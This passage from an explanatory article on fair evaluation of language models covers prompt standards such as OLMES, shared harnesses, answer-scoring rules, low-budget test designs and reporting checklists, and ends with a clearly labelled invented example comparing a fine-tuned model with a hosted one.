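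The last option is to decline to rank the models, as Susnjak did in May 2026, although no model had been withdrawn. With GPT-4.1 mini and a tuned prompt, the screening method reached an average accuracy of 83.3% on one systematic review. The benchmark's developers had published averages of 78% for all the models they tested on that review and 73% for GPT-4.1 mini over 24 reviews. Susnjak gives the figures as a rough indication of scale and says that a direct ranking would not be appropriate. Neither published average is for GPT-4.1 mini on that review alone, and the earlier test used a more elaborate prompt and asked for decisions on a rating scale.

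A reader choosing a product may not need results for a retired model. A new test of its successor is more useful for that choice, provided that the paper doesn't present the result as one about the retired model.

### What standards and shared harnesses settle

Copied scores would be much safer to use if everyone followed one documented set-up. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The standard fixes the layout of each question and five hand-picked worked examples per benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions, it usually also fixes a random sample of 1,000. Gu and colleagues publish every prompt and the reason for each choice.

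The standard also covers two ways of asking a multiple-choice question. In the letter form, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the completion form, the software puts each option after the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Models without instruction training, especially small ones, often do badly in the letter form.

The completion form needs a further rule, because a long answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one. With q for the question and a for an answer, three common ways to score an answer are

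plain score = ln P(a | q)

score per character = ln P(a | q)/(number of characters in a)

score relative to no question = ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

The choice of scoring rule can change which answer is picked, as an invented example shows. If the plain scores are −2.0 for "iron" and −5.2 for "molten basalt", the plain rule picks "iron". The second rule divides these scores by 4 and 13 characters, which gives −0.50 and −0.40, so it picks "molten basalt". The third rule subtracts each answer's score without the question. If those scores are −7.0 and −9.0, the results are 5.0 and 3.8, and the rule picks "iron" again. Gu and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 15 models and fixed one for each benchmark.

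Published scores on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, show what the standard is meant to prevent:

| Model | Hugging Face leaderboard, completion form | Meta's Llama 3 documentation | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

The last two models have almost equal scores on the leaderboard, but they are 11 points apart in Meta's figures, which come from the letter form, and 12 points apart in OLMES.

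OLMES solves only part of the problem of comparing a fine-tuned model with a hosted one. Gu and colleagues developed it on base models without instruction training, and it covers neither programming nor written answers. Its completion form needs probabilities that providers of hosted models seldom return in full. Gu and colleagues also accept a sample of 1,000 questions because differences in prompts usually matter more than the precision gained from a larger sample, but a group that wants to detect a gap of 2 points may need every available question.

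Shared harnesses such as lm-eval cover many more benchmarks, and groups that use them don't have to write their own marking code. If a group names the harness version and publishes its configuration, readers can see exactly what it ran, which they can't learn from the benchmark's name alone. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, in lm-eval, in another harness called HELM and in the original code, which gave very different scores and even ranked the models differently.

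A single standard prompt can also understate some models' abilities. Biderman and colleagues tested several open-weight models on ARC-Challenge without worked examples. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% in the completion form and 25.9% in the letter form, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% and 72.4%. Mistral's lead was 9.9 points in the completion form and 46.5 in the letter form. A standard that allowed only one form would have given either Falcon or Mistral its lower score. OLMES reduces this problem by allowing both forms, but it still gives every model the same wording and examples.

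It is better to report two scores for each model, one with the standard prompt and one with the best prompt found within the stated budget, than to let each group choose its own prompt. Free choice would bring back the unequal effort that standards are meant to remove. Other papers can reuse the standard-prompt score, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the standard prompt lowered each model's result. If the two scores rank the models differently, readers need to see both.

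Open reference baselines help more than a standard prompt because anyone can rerun them. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion weights on nine datasets and published the weights, intermediate versions, training logs and code. Their results also show that a weak published model can be a misleading baseline. EuroLLM-1.7B scored lower than one of their models trained with a thirteenth of the computing power, so a new training method could beat EuroLLM without being good. The reference models are small and have not been fine-tuned for particular tasks. They are useful for testing training data and methods, but not for comparing a fine-tuned model with a hosted product.

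### Options for small budgets

The full procedure is cheap when answers are short. At $10 per million output tokens and 500 tokens per answer, three runs on 500 questions cost $7.50. Testing ten candidate prompts on 100 other questions adds $5. Input tokens are extra, and staff time will probably cost more than the tokens.

Tests of agents can be more expensive. If a model writes a million tokens per task, one attempt at each of 50 tasks costs $500. If the two models get different results on a fifth of those tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 6 points, so only gaps of more than about 12 points would be distinguishable from noise.

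A group that can't afford the whole benchmark can save money in several ways:

- Test both models on the same random sample. With 200 questions and disagreement on a fifth of them, the test can show gaps of more than about 6 points.
- Spend on more questions before more repeats, unless the benchmark is so small that there are no more to add.
- Use public logs from an organisation that has already run the hosted model, and run only the new model under the same conditions.
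- Compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, and make no claim about hosted ones.

The last option costs no money for hosted models, and ACL Rolling Review's guidance protects authors who choose it. Similarly, Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with the smallest open model that can do the job and check it on a hand-labelled sample of their own texts. For someone with one particular task, a few hundred such labels can be more informative than a large public benchmark, because they come from the texts the person needs to analyse, which are also less likely to be in any model's training data.

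### Reporting the result

A checklist can remind authors what to record while they can still find it. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present one with 14 items in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They revised their candidate items after consulting 68 experts, then kept those that more than two thirds of a second panel of 80 voted to include. The items include the model's exact version, when and how it was accessed, the settings and number of runs, any memory carried over between sessions, the exact prompts, and any processing of the answers.

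The checklist suits studies that use a language model as a tool but is less complete for comparisons. Comparison with other models, the risk of leaked test material and full transcripts are optional because they did not reach the threshold, but all three are essential for a claim that one model beats another. Feuerriegel and colleagues also admit that some of them were on the expert panel, and that some parts of the world were better represented than others.

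Michaelov and colleagues offer a shorter but stricter checklist for whether each model behind a general claim is clearly identified, stable and available to others for checking. A model that outsiders can reach only through an API will usually fail it, and researchers then have to justify using that model. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat a missing or weak justification as grounds for rejection. That is reasonable for a claim about language models in general, but too strict for a claim about one product at a stated date.

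Completing a checklist doesn't make a comparison fair, since a paper can fully report a one-sided prompt search. An earlier checklist also brought no visible improvement in radiology papers within its first months. The most useful habit may be to write the claim last and limit it to what the checklist entries support.

The following entry is invented, including the models, the company and all the numbers. An insurance company has fine-tuned an open-weight model, Lark-8B, to sort customers' letters into 12 categories. It wants to know whether the fine-tuned model can replace Meridian 3, a hosted model.

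| Invented entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the fine-tuned Lark-8B at most 3 points less accurate than Meridian 3 on the company's letters? The company set the margin before the test. |
| Models | Lark-8B before and after fine-tuning on 6,000 labelled letters; Meridian 3, snapshot meridian-3-2026-09-14 |
| Access | Lark-8B on the company's own computers; Meridian 3 through its developer's own API, 3 to 12 November 2026 |
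| Test set | 800 letters from October 2026, none of them in the training data; two employees labelled each letter |
| Settings | Each developer's recommended temperature; limit of 2,000 tokens; medium reasoning effort for Meridian 3 |
| Prompt search | 12 prompts for each model, tested on the same 200 other letters; full prompts in the appendix |
| Use of labelled data | Meridian 3 and the base model each saw the ten most similar training letters in the prompt; the fine-tuned model saw none |
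| Harness check | Published score for Lark-8B on a public news-sorting test, 71.2%; score in the company's harness, 70.9% |
| Average accuracy, five runs | Fine-tuned Lark-8B 88.0%; Meridian 3 86.5%; base model 80.5%; Meridian 3 without examples 79.0% |
| Lead over Meridian 3, paired | 1.5 points, 95% interval −0.7 to +3.7 |
| Gain over the base model, paired | 7.5 points, 95% interval +5.1 to +9.9 |
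| Drift check | 200 letters again on 28 November; 9 marks changed, against 8 between two runs on 3 November |
| Published material | Code, prompts, and each model's answer and mark for every letter; the letters stay private because they contain personal data |
| Claim | On these letters, the fine-tuned model was at most 3 points less accurate than the September snapshot of Meridian 3. The test did not show that it was more accurate. Fine-tuning improved on the base model. |

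If the company had tested Meridian 3 without examples, it would have reported a 9-point lead.
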